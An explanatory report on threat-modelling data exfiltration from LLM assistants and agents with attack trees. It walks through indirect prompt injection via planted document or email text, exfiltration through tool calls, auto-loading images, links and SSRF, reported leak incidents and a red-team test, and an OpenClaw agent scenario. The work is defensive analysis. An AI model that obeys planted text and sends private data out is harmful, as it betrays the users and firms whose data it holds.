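# Attack trees for data exfiltration from LLM applications with retrieval and tools

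## LLM applications, data exfiltration and attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it branch out below. The analyst splits each step into smaller ones until more detail stops being useful. An article by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, *Attack Trees* (1999), made the method widely known, and analysts have since drawn attack trees for power grids, aircraft electronics and elections.

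Applications that run on a large language model (LLM) are a newer subject. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many companies now give their staff an LLM assistant that searches the firm's own documents and can act through other software, for instance by sending email. Confidential text passes through such an assistant all day. The most important attack here is data exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who has no right to it.

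### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant what notice period the firm agreed with its cleaning contractor. The question passes through much the same parts as in the generic retrieval-augmented system that Ward and Harguess (2025) describe in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*: a chat window, an embedding model, a vector store and the LLM.

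Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the company's documents into pieces, and an embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database called the vector store holds these lists along with the text. Employees wrote most of the text, but some comes from the contractor's emails and PDF files, so outsiders control part of it. If the store, or an interface to it, answers requests from the internet without proper authentication, an outsider can already read the data at this point without going through the LLM.

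The employee controls the wording of the question. The application converts the question into numbers in the same way, then searches the store and takes the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. This search is the retrieval step.

Retrieval selects text by its closeness in meaning to the query without checking permissions, so a question about pay will match the salary file whoever types it. The application therefore needs a retrieval filter, a rule that limits the results to documents the user may read. Developers write this rule, and it typically depends on permission labels that have to match those on the original files. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the open software security community OWASP, describes one failure in which several groups share a vector store and a query from one group returns another group's text. The data then leaves in an ordinary answer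 to a user with a valid login.

Next the application joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved pieces into a single input for the model. This input now contains text written by the developer, the employee and the authors of the documents, who may include the contractor. If the company rents its model, the application also sends the whole input to the provider, normally under a contract that permits it.

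The model responds with an answer or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a function, such as a web search, and gives the values to pass to it; ordinary code then runs the function. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes how models chain these calls into longer workflows without human intervention, and how private data can leak through tools for email, databases and web search. Everyone whose words are in the model's input has some influence on the calls it writes. The result of a call usually goes back into the input, so the outside author of a fetched web page gains some influence too.

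Attackers can use an LLM application's tools to extract data in many ways. The security company Zenity, which worked with the research organisation MITRE on a catalogue of such techniques, lists emails, documents, customer records and generated images as possible carriers of stolen data. A tool that fetches web addresses also creates a risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Because the request comes from the company's own server, it may reach internal systems that an outsider cannot.

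The last stage is the display, where the chat window turns the model's text into a formatted page. If the text contains the address of an image, the browser may request that image immediately, without a click, and the address can carry data to whoever runs the server. The software developer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening an email triggered requests that could send data outside.

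### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The contractor's PDF might contain a sentence addressed to the model instead of a human reader. If the model acts on it, the contractor has carried out an indirect prompt injection, so called because the text arrived in content the model read rather than in a message from the user.

Older software has had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs have no equivalent fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts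 the next token from all of them. A developer can label a passage as data, but the label is only more tokens in that sequence. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds privileges and someone without them can get it to use them. On this view, designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but they may never remove the flaw.

The telephone network once had the same problem. Control commands shared a channel with callers' voices, so the right whistle could operate the switch (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. It is hard to see how to do the same for an assistant that is useful because it reads ordinary language and acts on it.

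Not every injection works. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios of indirect injection against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in "auto mode", in which software approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison, who reports the result, would like more independent confirmation. The same month, he described how the researcher Ayush Paul had got a different product, the Claude chat assistant, to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw. The two findings are compatible because a fixed set of scenarios gives good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps looking for an untested one. In an attack tree, "the model follows planted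 text" is therefore a step whose likelihood depends on the product and may be low.

### Three conditions that must hold together

A successful injection does not steal data by itself. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions for theft through an injection: the application has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. The cleaning contractor's case meets all three if the store holds confidential files, the contractor's PDF is among the documents, and the assistant can send email or display external images.

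The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot get text to the model. Without a way to send data out, planted text may still corrupt an answer, but the attacker receives nothing. In an attack tree, a goal that requires every part to succeed is an AND node.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. He notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out of the application. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes the same approach by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the mode does not stop injected text from reaching the model.

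A single tool can meet all three conditions, so counting tools is a poor check for them. A GitHub connector, for example, could read public issues, which anyone may write, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that put the private code where outsiders could see it.

### The vocabulary of attack trees

The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal. A leaf is a step that the analyst does not split further and can assign a cost or a likelihood. The nodes in between are intermediate goals. The attacker reaches an OR node when any one of its children succeeds, and an AND node only when all of them do. When the order also matters, analysts use a sequential AND, which *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) defines as a node whose children must succeed in the specified sequence.

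Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) discuss a very small attack tree in *An ontological lens on attack trees*. The attacker's goal, at the root, is to get someone's PIN. A thief can either steal the victim's notebook (*n*) or break the encryption, which works only if the thief intercepts transactions (*t*) and those transactions use a weak form of the RSA cipher (*p*). As a logical formula, the tree is *n* ∨ (*t* ∧ *p*), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

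An attack path is a set of leaves that together achieve the root. A path is minimal if removing any leaf makes it fail. The PIN tree has two minimal paths, {*n*} and {*t*, *p*}. The set {*n*, *t*, *p*} also achieves the root, but it includes unnecessary steps.

Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* defines the meaning of a tree as its collection of attacks. An OR node collects all the attacks of its children, while an AND node's attacks are all the combinations formed by joining one attack from each child. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they give the same collection. This definition ignores order, so a sequential AND adds information that the collection leaves out.

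An indented list can show a tree as well as a drawing can, but an "and" beside a line can leave readers unsure whether it joins that line to its neighbours or joins the items beneath it (Shostack, 2014, *Threat Modeling*). In the following tree, the word in brackets always applies to the lines directly beneath it.

- Goal: obtain confidential text from the company assistant's documents (OR)
  - Prompt injection: text that the attacker has planted makes the model collect private data and send it out. (sequential AND)
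    - *a*: the attacker's text enters the model's input
    - *b*: the model follows it and picks out private data
    - An exit channel carries the data to the attacker (OR)
      - *c*: a tool call, such as an email
      - *d*: an image that the display loads automatically
  - Failed retrieval filter: the search gives a user text from documents that this user may not read. (AND)
    - *e*: the attacker has a login to the assistant
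    - *f*: the filter lets a forbidden document into the results, and its text into the answer
  - Exposed store: an outsider reads the document database, or an interface to it, without proper authentication. (AND)
    - *g*: the outsider finds the address
    - *h*: the store returns documents without proper authentication
  - Server-side request forgery: the attacker makes the company's server send a request that gives access to private data. (AND)
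    - *i*: the attacker controls the address of the request
    - *j*: the request reaches private data, and the data reaches the attacker

Willison's three conditions are under prompt injection, with untrusted content at *a*, private data at *b*, and the exit channel in the node below them. The whole tree is (*a* ∧ *b* ∧ (*c* ∨ *d*)) ∨ (*e* ∧ *f*) ∨ (*g* ∧ *h*) ∨ (*i* ∧ *j*), which gives five attack paths, two of them by injection. The routes can also combine. For example, planted text might cause a forged server request, which might then serve as the exit channel. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a node to have several parents for such cases, so an attack "tree" is strictly a graph without loops.

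### What a tree adds to a list of threats

Most teams that secure LLM applications start from a list of risks, and the best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to OWASP (2026), the 2026 edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert judgment. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order: (1) prompt injection, (2) sensitive information disclosure, (3) excessive agency, (4) the supply chain, (5) poisoned data or models, (6) uncontrolled use of computing resources, (7) misinformation, (8) exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, (9) vector and embedding weaknesses, and (10) improper output handling.

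These entries correspond to different parts of the attack tree. Sensitive information disclosure is the root, the attacker's goal. Prompt injection is one route to it, but the attacker also needs a way to get the data out. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, often provides one. A failed retrieval filter belongs under the ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* places SSRF under the tenth, improper output handling. None of the ten titles names an exposed store, which is an ordinary access control failure that doesn't require a language model.

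The ranking is still useful for deciding what to look for. But it covers every kind of LLM application and every kind of harm, so a low rank is little evidence of how much a weakness matters in a particular assistant. An attacker may be able to steal data from that assistant using only the ninth-ranked weakness, but can't steal any with the first-ranked one unless there is also a way to send the data out.

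MITRE keeps a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, which it describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, modelled on its older ATT&CK catalogue for conventional systems and with evidence from real attacks and demonstrations by security teams. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from one project. Some entries could go into the tree almost unchanged. One covers prompting an AI service to fetch data from its document store, much like leaf *b*, and another covers exfiltration through an agent's tools, which is leaf *c*.

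A catalogue can thus supply many of the leaves. Among other uses, Shostack recommends trees for organising threats that an analyst has found by other means. The analyst needs to know the particular application to place the ANDs and ORs, which determine how much a repair helps. If the company stops its chat window from loading external images, it removes the path {*a*, *b*, *d*} but leaves {*a*, *b*, *c*} open. If it also removes every tool that can send data outside, it closes the injection route, even though the model may still follow planted text. Neither change would make an exposed store harder to read.

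## Schneier's safe and the arithmetic of the cheapest attack

The tree for the company assistant has four routes to the documents. An analyst can compare them by giving each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and combining the values up to the root. Schneier demonstrated this method in 1999 with a simpler example, a thief who wants to open a safe.

The simplest values for a leaf are "possible" and "impossible". In Schneier's example, two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing someone who knows the combination. These labels don't show which attack is easier, so the next step is to put a price on every leaf.

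The patent *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998) prices the same tree. It puts a bribe at $60,000 and a threat at $20,000, whereas the article's discussion implies the reverse. The tree below follows the article on those two leaves and the patent on the others. Schneier offers all the figures as illustrations, not estimates for a real safe.

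- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000, needs special equipment
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe the person: $20,000
      - Threaten the person: $60,000
      - Blackmail the person: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to a conversation: $20,000, needs special equipment
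        - Get the person to say the combination: $40,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000, needs special equipment
  - Get the installer to fit the safe badly: $100,000

The analyst calculates costs from the bottom of the tree up. To eavesdrop, the thief must both listen in and get someone to say the combination, so the AND node costs the sum of its children, $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. An OR node needs only one child, so it costs as much as its cheapest child. Getting the combination from someone who knows it therefore costs $20,000, the price of a bribe. Finding it written down costs $75,000, so learning the combination also costs $20,000. The root's four children cost $30,000, $20,000, $10,000 and $100,000, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open for $10,000. The analyst can identify this attack by following the cheapest child down from the root.

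Raising the cost of any other attack leaves the root at $10,000, so a better lock would not deter this thief. Schneier makes the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether its RSA keys should have 1,024 or 2,048 bits, but an attacker could more easily record the victim's keystrokes or modify the program on the victim's hard drive, and a longer key would not make either attack harder.

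The figure at the root also depends on how complete the tree is. A new child under an OR node can lower the minimum but never raise it, so if the analyst has missed an attack, the true cost may be lower than $10,000. To account for this, the patent adds a leaf for an "unknown attack" under OR nodes. The leaf's cost should be low if the analyst has spent little time looking for attacks, and high if the search was thorough. This cost is a guess, but an analyst who omits the leaf implicitly assumes that no unknown attack is cheaper than the known ones.

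### Budgets, equipment and "what if" questions

Schneier suggests that if the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the analyst should consider only attacks that cost less than that. This excludes blackmail and improper installation, leaving six of the tree's eight attacks. A thief with a $50,000 budget could only pick the lock, bribe someone or cut the safe open. That thief could afford either step of eavesdropping but not both, so the analyst has to check the totals at AND nodes as well as the costs of the leaves.

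A ban on special equipment removes picking and cutting. It also removes eavesdropping, because one of its two required steps needs equipment. The cheapest remaining attack is the $20,000 bribe. The analyst must apply the ban before taking the minimum. Otherwise, only cutting reaches the root, and the ban then removes it, leaving no attack.

If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack without special equipment becomes threatening that person, at $60,000. The bribe costs $60,000 more than before, but the thief's minimum cost rises by only $40,000. The pay rise makes no difference to a thief with cutting tools, who can still cut open the safe for $10,000. This is why Schneier wants analysts to combine the tree with knowledge of the likely attackers. Bored graduate students will probably not bribe anyone, while organised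 criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison.

Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when an analyst can safely delete nodes in this way. For costs, deletion is safe if every part of an attack meets the condition whenever the whole attack does. A budget limit qualifies because no part can cost more than the whole. Deletion is unsafe with a condition such as "does not cost exactly 10". In their example, an attack has three steps that cost 5 each, and two of them form an intermediate goal that costs 10. Deleting this goal leaves an "attack" with a single step, although the real attack costs 15, meets the condition and should have stayed unchanged.

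### The general rule for costs

In general, the cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its leaves, and the minimum cost of a tree is the smallest such sum. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of leaf *x* and *A* is an attack path, then *c*(*A*) = Σ *c*(*x*) over all *x* in *A*, and the root's value is the minimum of *c*(*A*) over all attack paths. For the company assistant, with each letter now standing for the cost of its leaf, the minimum is

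min(*a* + *b* + min(*c*, *d*), *e* + *f*, *g* + *h*, *i* + *j*).

Blocking external images removes *d*, which raises the attacker's minimum cost only if *d* was cheaper than *c* and injection was the cheapest route. The injection route is a sequential AND, but the order of the steps does not affect their total cost, so the ordinary rule for AND nodes applies.

The bottom-up method is fast because it never lists the attacks. As Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, point out, it visits each node once, while the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Mauw and Oostdijk showed why the shortcut is legitimate. An OR node discards its dearer children before the analyst knows what the AND nodes above it will add. This is harmless because adding *x* to the cheaper of two options gives the same result as adding *x*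 to both and then taking the cheaper:

*x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*).

Other measures work the same way but use different operations. For the minimum skill an attacker needs, an AND node takes the maximum of its children, because the attacker must manage the hardest step. The maximum also works for ratings such as low, moderate and high. For time, an AND node takes the sum if the attacker does the steps one after another, but the maximum if they can do them in parallel.

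Mauw and Oostdijk also give a measure for which the shortcut fails, the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose an attack needs step *x*, which costs 5 to block, and either *y* or *z*, which cost 3 each to block. Blocking the cheapest step in each of the attacks {*x*, *y*} and {*x*, *z*} costs 3 + 3 = 6. Working up the tree gives min(5, 3 + 3) = 5. The lower figure is the sensible one here, since blocking *x* once stops both attacks.

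### The likeliest attack and the chance that any attack succeeds

If the leaves are independent, meaning success at one does not change the chance of success at another, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of its leaves' probabilities. In the small tree for stealing a PIN, Budde and Stoelinga assign a probability of 0.07 to stealing the notebook, 0.95 to intercepting transactions and 0.01 to weak encryption. The attack on the encryption has a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. An OR node takes the maximum, so the most likely attack is stealing the notebook, at 0.07.

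If thieves try both attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.0095), or about 0.079. For this calculation, the value of an OR node is one minus the product of its children's chances of failure. An analyst can still calculate this from the bottom up if no leaf appears in more than one place.

For the safe, the two quantities are further apart. In Schneier's patent, cutting is the attack most likely to succeed, at 80%, followed by picking the lock at 70%, finding the combination written down at 30% and bribery at 25%. Threats, blackmail and a bad installation each have a 15% chance, and eavesdropping has 60% × 20% = 12%. If thieves try all eight attacks independently, at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. The patent also lists how often a thief might choose each attack, such as 30% for cutting and 30% for picking the lock. A thief who makes one attempt,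 chosen at random with these frequencies, succeeds about 53% of the time.

The right number to use at an OR node depends on how the attacker behaves. Oliveira and colleagues note that taking the maximum assumes the attacker picks the option most likely to succeed, and that analysts usually leave this assumption unstated. If the attacker can try several options in turn, the chance that at least one succeeds is a better fit.

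The patent's rule for OR nodes incorrectly adds the probabilities of independent children, which would give 262% for the safe. Addition is correct only if no two attacks can both succeed. For two independent attacks, the analyst must subtract the probability that both succeed, which gives P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A*) × P(*B*).

Independence can also fail at AND nodes. In the injection route, a model that has followed planted text and collected private data (*b*) may be more likely than usual to write the tool call that sends the data out (*c*). The analyst should then multiply by the probability of *c* given *b*.

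### When two branches share a step

The simple rules assume that each leaf appears in only one place. Suppose an attacker needs to get into two systems. An administrator's password, *a*, opens both, but step *b* would also open the first and step *c* the second. The tree is AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*a*, *c*)). If *a* costs 5 and *b* and *c* cost 3 each, the bottom-up rule gives min(5, 3) + min(5, 3) = 6, even though the attacker could get into both systems with the password for 5.

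The rule fails here because it evaluates each OR node separately. At each node 3 is less than 5, so it selects *b* and *c*, even though *a* alone would satisfy both nodes.

Budde and Stoelinga give an example where the method fails for another reason, AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*b*, *c*)) with costs of 3, 1 and 4. Step *b* is the cheaper option at both OR nodes, so the method counts its cost twice and gives 2 instead of 1. Removing duplicates would correct this result but not the one for the password, where the selected steps, *b* and *c*, are different.

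Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong result. If *a*, *b* and *c* each succeed half the time, each OR node in the password tree has a probability of 0.75, and multiplying the two gives 0.5625. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, because success at *a* opens both systems.

Attacks on an LLM application are likely to share steps. For example, planted text in the assistant's input might start either an email leak or a forged server request. The attacker needs only one of these, so the minimum cost is still correct. But both attacks fail if the text never reaches the model, so they are not independent, and the simple rule overstates the chance that at least one succeeds.

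One remedy is to check every set of leaves and count each leaf once. With *n* leaves there are 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 leaves and a billion for 30. Budde and Stoelinga instead use a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about which steps the attacker takes. For the two locked systems, the first question can be whether the attacker gets the password. If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 5; otherwise, the attacker needs both *b* and *c*, at a cost of 6. The cheapest path through the chart is the cheapest attack, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can also list the second cheapest, the third and so on.

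This algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which is often small for attack trees but in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every such tree. They left open how to efficiently analyse trees that have both shared steps and sequential ANDs, a combination that matters for measures such as time, which depend on the order of steps.

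### Cost against damage

The cheapest attack may not be the one that does the most harm. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, use the example of a factory whose production an attacker wants to stop. The attacker can launch a cyberattack, at a cost of 1, or destroy the production robot by forcing a way in (cost 2) and planting a bomb (cost 3). A halt in production does $200,000 of damage, the loss of the robot adds $100,000, and the forced entry adds $10,000. Even an attacker who never stops production can therefore do some damage. The three steps allow eight combinations:

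| Steps taken | Cost | Damage | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Forced entry | 2 | $10,000 | No |
| Bomb | 3 | $0 | No |
| Cyberattack and forced entry | 3 | $210,000 | Yes |
| Cyberattack and bomb | 4 | $200,000 | No |
| Forced entry and bomb | 5 | $310,000 | Yes |
| All three | 6 | $310,000 | No |

The Pareto front contains the combinations that no other combination beats. One combination beats another if it costs no more, does at least as much damage, and is better in at least one of these respects. The defender can use the front to find the most damage an attacker could do with a given budget. A budget of 2 allows $200,000 of damage, and a budget of 4 allows only $10,000 more. A budget of 5 is enough to destroy the robot, which raises the damage to $310,000.

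An analyst can calculate the front from the bottom up but has to record more than cost and damage at each node. Planting the bomb costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so it looks worse than doing nothing, but an analyst who discarded it at that point would miss the attack on the robot. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore also record whether each partial attack achieves the node's goal, and keep those that may become useful higher up the tree.

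Even in a tree without shared steps, this problem is much harder than finding the minimum cost. Suppose a root has many leaves, each with a cost and a damage value, and the root adds no damage. Asking whether an attacker with a given budget can do a given amount of damage is then the same as the knapsack problem, which asks whether items worth a certain total can be packed within a weight limit. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. A proposed attack is also quick to check, by adding up its costs and damage, so the attack-tree problem is NP-complete too.

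The front can also be very large. If a tree has n leaves with costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each does damage equal to its cost, all 2ⁿ combinations are on the front. Practical cases can still be manageable. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga's experiments, the bottom-up method cut the computing time from several hours to under 0.1 seconds. For trees with shared steps, they use integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of whole-number values under constraints.

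The front changes if steps can fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give the cyberattack a 20% chance of success, the bomb 40% and the forced entry 90%, and assume that the attacker pays for every step in advance. The expected damage is $40,000 for the cyberattack alone, $117,000 for the forced entry and bomb, and about $143,000 for all three steps. Taking all three steps was pointless when success was certain, but it is now on the front because the cyberattack may still stop production if the attack on the robot fails.

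### Attackers who weigh cost, gain and risk together

A criminal who wants to make money will not necessarily choose the cheapest attack or the likeliest. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, argue that such an attacker weighs cost, gain, the chance of success and the risk of punishment together. They calculate the attacker's expected outcome as

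−Cost + *p* × (Gain − π₁) − (1 − *p*) × π₀,

where *p* is the probability of success, π₁ is the average penalty after a successful attack and π₀ the average penalty after a failed one. A rational attacker in this model chooses the attack with the highest outcome and stays away if every outcome is negative.

Their main example is a software company whose competitor might steal unfinished code and release a product first, for a gain of $6 million. The example comes from a real company, but with altered figures. The competitor has three ways to get the code:

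| Way to get the code | Cost | Chance of success | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
| Attack the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | +$4,289 |
| Burgle the office | $101,000 | 45% | +$2,489,000 |

If the tree showed only costs, the company would focus on the network. Burglary costs about nine times as much as a network attack but is far more profitable because it is much more likely to succeed. The competitor must then turn the code into a product, which costs another $1 million and may fail or end in court. Even with that cost and those risks included, the expected outcome is $319,000, so the theft is worth attempting.

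Buldas and colleagues then compare two security packages. One costs $2 million and halves the chance that a burglar gets in and obtains the code, which reduces the competitor's expected outcome to −$896,000. The other costs $1 million and doubles the chance of catching the burglar, but the competitor's expected outcome is still $219,000. The more expensive package is the better choice in this model because only that package makes the theft unprofitable.

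These verdicts can be sensitive to the estimates. If the code were worth $5 million to the competitor instead of $6 million, the competitor would expect to lose about $86,000 even without either package, and the company would not need the extra protection. The ranking of the three ways to get the code is much more robust because burglary leads by a wide margin. The model also assumes that attackers want money, so it is a poor fit for someone who wants to cause fear.

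Combining the measures also makes the calculation less reliable. Buldas and colleagues choose the most profitable child at each OR node and acknowledge that this can miss the best attack overall. Suppose the gain is 100 and there are no penalties. Option *x* costs 10 and succeeds half the time, for an outcome of 40. Option *y* costs 45 and succeeds 90% of the time, for an outcome of 45, so the OR node selects *y*. If the attacker also needs a free step that works half the time, the outcome of *y* falls to 0 while that of *x* is 15. To be certain of finding the best attack, an analyst would have to try every combination of choices, which takes 2ᵐ calculations for *m* OR nodes with two children each. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) cites work by Willemson and Jürgenson that orders the leaves to make the calculation more efficient.

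### Attack–defence trees

Schneier's tree represented the pay rise for the person who knows the combination only as a higher price for a bribe. An attack–defence tree gives countermeasures their own nodes. In the definition that Kordy and colleagues use, every node belongs to either the attacker or the defender. A node may have children of its own type, joined by AND or OR, which split it into smaller steps. It may also have one child of the opposite type, which counters it, so a defence can counter an attack and be countered by another attack in turn.

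Their example is an attack on a server:

- Attack the server (OR)
  - Insider attack (AND)
    - Connect from inside the network: €100
    - Obtain a colleague's login: €200
  - Steal the server: €400
  - Attack from outside
    - Countermeasure: a properly configured firewall

Kordy and colleagues assume that the firewall works, so they delete the attack from outside before calculating. The minimum cost is then min(€100 + €200, €400) = €300. If the attack from outside cost €150 without the firewall, the firewall would raise the minimum from €150 to €300. Spending more on the firewall would not raise the minimum further, because the insider attack would already be the cheapest.

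If the attacker finds a way past the firewall for €50, the attack from outside becomes possible again, and the minimum falls to €150 + €50 = €200. A defence with no known way past it adds an infinite cost to its branch, which has the same effect as deleting the branch.

The rules for AND and OR swap at the defender's nodes. If either of two defences is enough to stop an attack, the attacker must defeat both and pay the sum of their costs. If the defence works only when both parts are in place, the attacker needs to defeat only the part that is cheaper to defeat.

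Deleting a branch overstates the effect of a defence that works only some of the time, such as a filter for planted text. The analyst can instead lower the probability of the step that the defence hinders, or raise that step's cost, as Schneier did with the bribe.

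## OpenClaw: building a tree for a personal agent

Schneier's attack tree for a safe gives the branches and a price for every leaf, but an analyst starting on a real application has neither. MATRA, a threat-modelling method published in May 2026, is a procedure for finding the branches and scoring them without prices or probabilities. Its developers demonstrated it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes OpenClaw as a way to give an AI model small ongoing jobs, such as watching a mailbox and alerting its owner on Telegram.

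### The deployment

In this scenario, the agent's owner is a solo developer who sells an online booking platform to other businesses. The developer instructs the agent through Telegram, for example to look up the latest sign-ups or find out why a customer is getting errors. The agent also reads and answers customers' support messages through an email plugin. It can run shell commands (typed commands that control the computer), browse the web, change files, send messages and keep notes in long-term memory. It runs on Anthropic's Claude.

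The website, the payment software and a reporting dashboard share one production database, which holds all the platform's customer details, bookings and invoices. The agent queries this database with shell commands. The database password is in a file in the agent's workspace, next to the keys for several outside services.

The developer is fictional, but the settings follow OpenClaw's documented features and defaults, with the email plugin added because many users install one. Sandboxing, which runs the agent's tools in a closed-off environment, is off. TechSpot reports that it is still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026.

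### From a map of the system to a list of harms

The analyst begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. In the OpenClaw diagram, nearly every arrow runs through the gateway, the process that connects the message channels, Claude and the tools. The arrows for email and Telegram point both ways, so the analyst can see before drawing any tree that the model can receive email from strangers and send messages to them.

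The next step is to list the assets. MATRA lists seven: the credentials for outside services, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's history and memory, the agent itself, the database, and the platform's end users. The end users are included because the agent writes to customers in the developer's name, so someone who controlled the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

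The analyst then asks the system's owners how much harm could result if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They rate the harm as low, moderate or high. For a deliberate attack, the rating is the same whoever the attacker is, because a leaked customer list does the same damage whoever obtains it. The owners rate accidents separately.

The ratings lead to nine impact scenarios, three of which concern the database: someone steals customer records, booking records become corrupted, or heavy queries bring the platform down. Because eight of the nine scenarios have a high impact, their ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood, which the attack trees are used to assess.

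### From a harm to the leaves

To choose the attackers for a tree, an analyst using MATRA starts with a list of possible threat sources from NIST, the US standards agency, and keeps those with a credible motive and a way in. For the booking platform, four remain: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between the two, and accidents. Accidents are included because the agent acts without asking for confirmation and may misunderstand an instruction.

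MATRA treats a malicious customer as the most realistic attacker. Customers can write to the support address, and the agent reads what they send. In the scenario most relevant to this report, the attacker wants the records of the platform's other customers.

The analyst splits this goal in three stages. The impact splits into objectives, which the attacker must all achieve. Each objective splits into techniques, which are general ways of achieving it, and each technique into vectors. A vector is a technique applied to a particular part of this system, and it forms a leaf of the tree. Theft has two objectives, steering the agent and getting the data out. A shortened version of the tree looks like this:

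- Goal: obtain other customers' records from the booking platform (AND)
  - Steer the agent (OR)
    - Direct prompt injection (OR)
      - An email to the support address
      - A Telegram message to the agent
    - Indirect prompt injection (OR)
      - A web page that the agent reads
      - A file in the agent's workspace
  - Get the data out (OR)
    - Through a tool (OR)
      - A shell command that contacts an outside server
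      - An email that the agent sends
      - A page that the agent's browser opens
    - Through the display of an answer in Telegram (OR)
      - An image that loads automatically
      - A link

Steering the agent combines leaves *a* and *b* from the company assistant's tree: the attacker's text enters the model's input, and the model follows it. The customer's email counts as direct injection because the inbox is one of the agent's own message channels. An analyst could reasonably classify it as indirect injection, but the score would be the same because both techniques are under the same OR node.

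The techniques can come from catalogues such as ATLAS, whose entries MITRE (2026) matched to OpenClaw incidents in February 2026. The vectors have to come from the data-flow diagram, because they depend on details that no catalogue includes, such as the fact that this developer's agent answers support email.

The analyst should also check each vector against the product's behaviour. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an unknown sender normally receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Under that default, a customer the developer has not approved cannot use the Telegram vector but can still achieve the objective through the email vector.

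### Scoring without prices

MATRA scores every vector in words, in two steps. The analyst first compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. The result is the capability fit, a rating of how well the attacker can handle the vector:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
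| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

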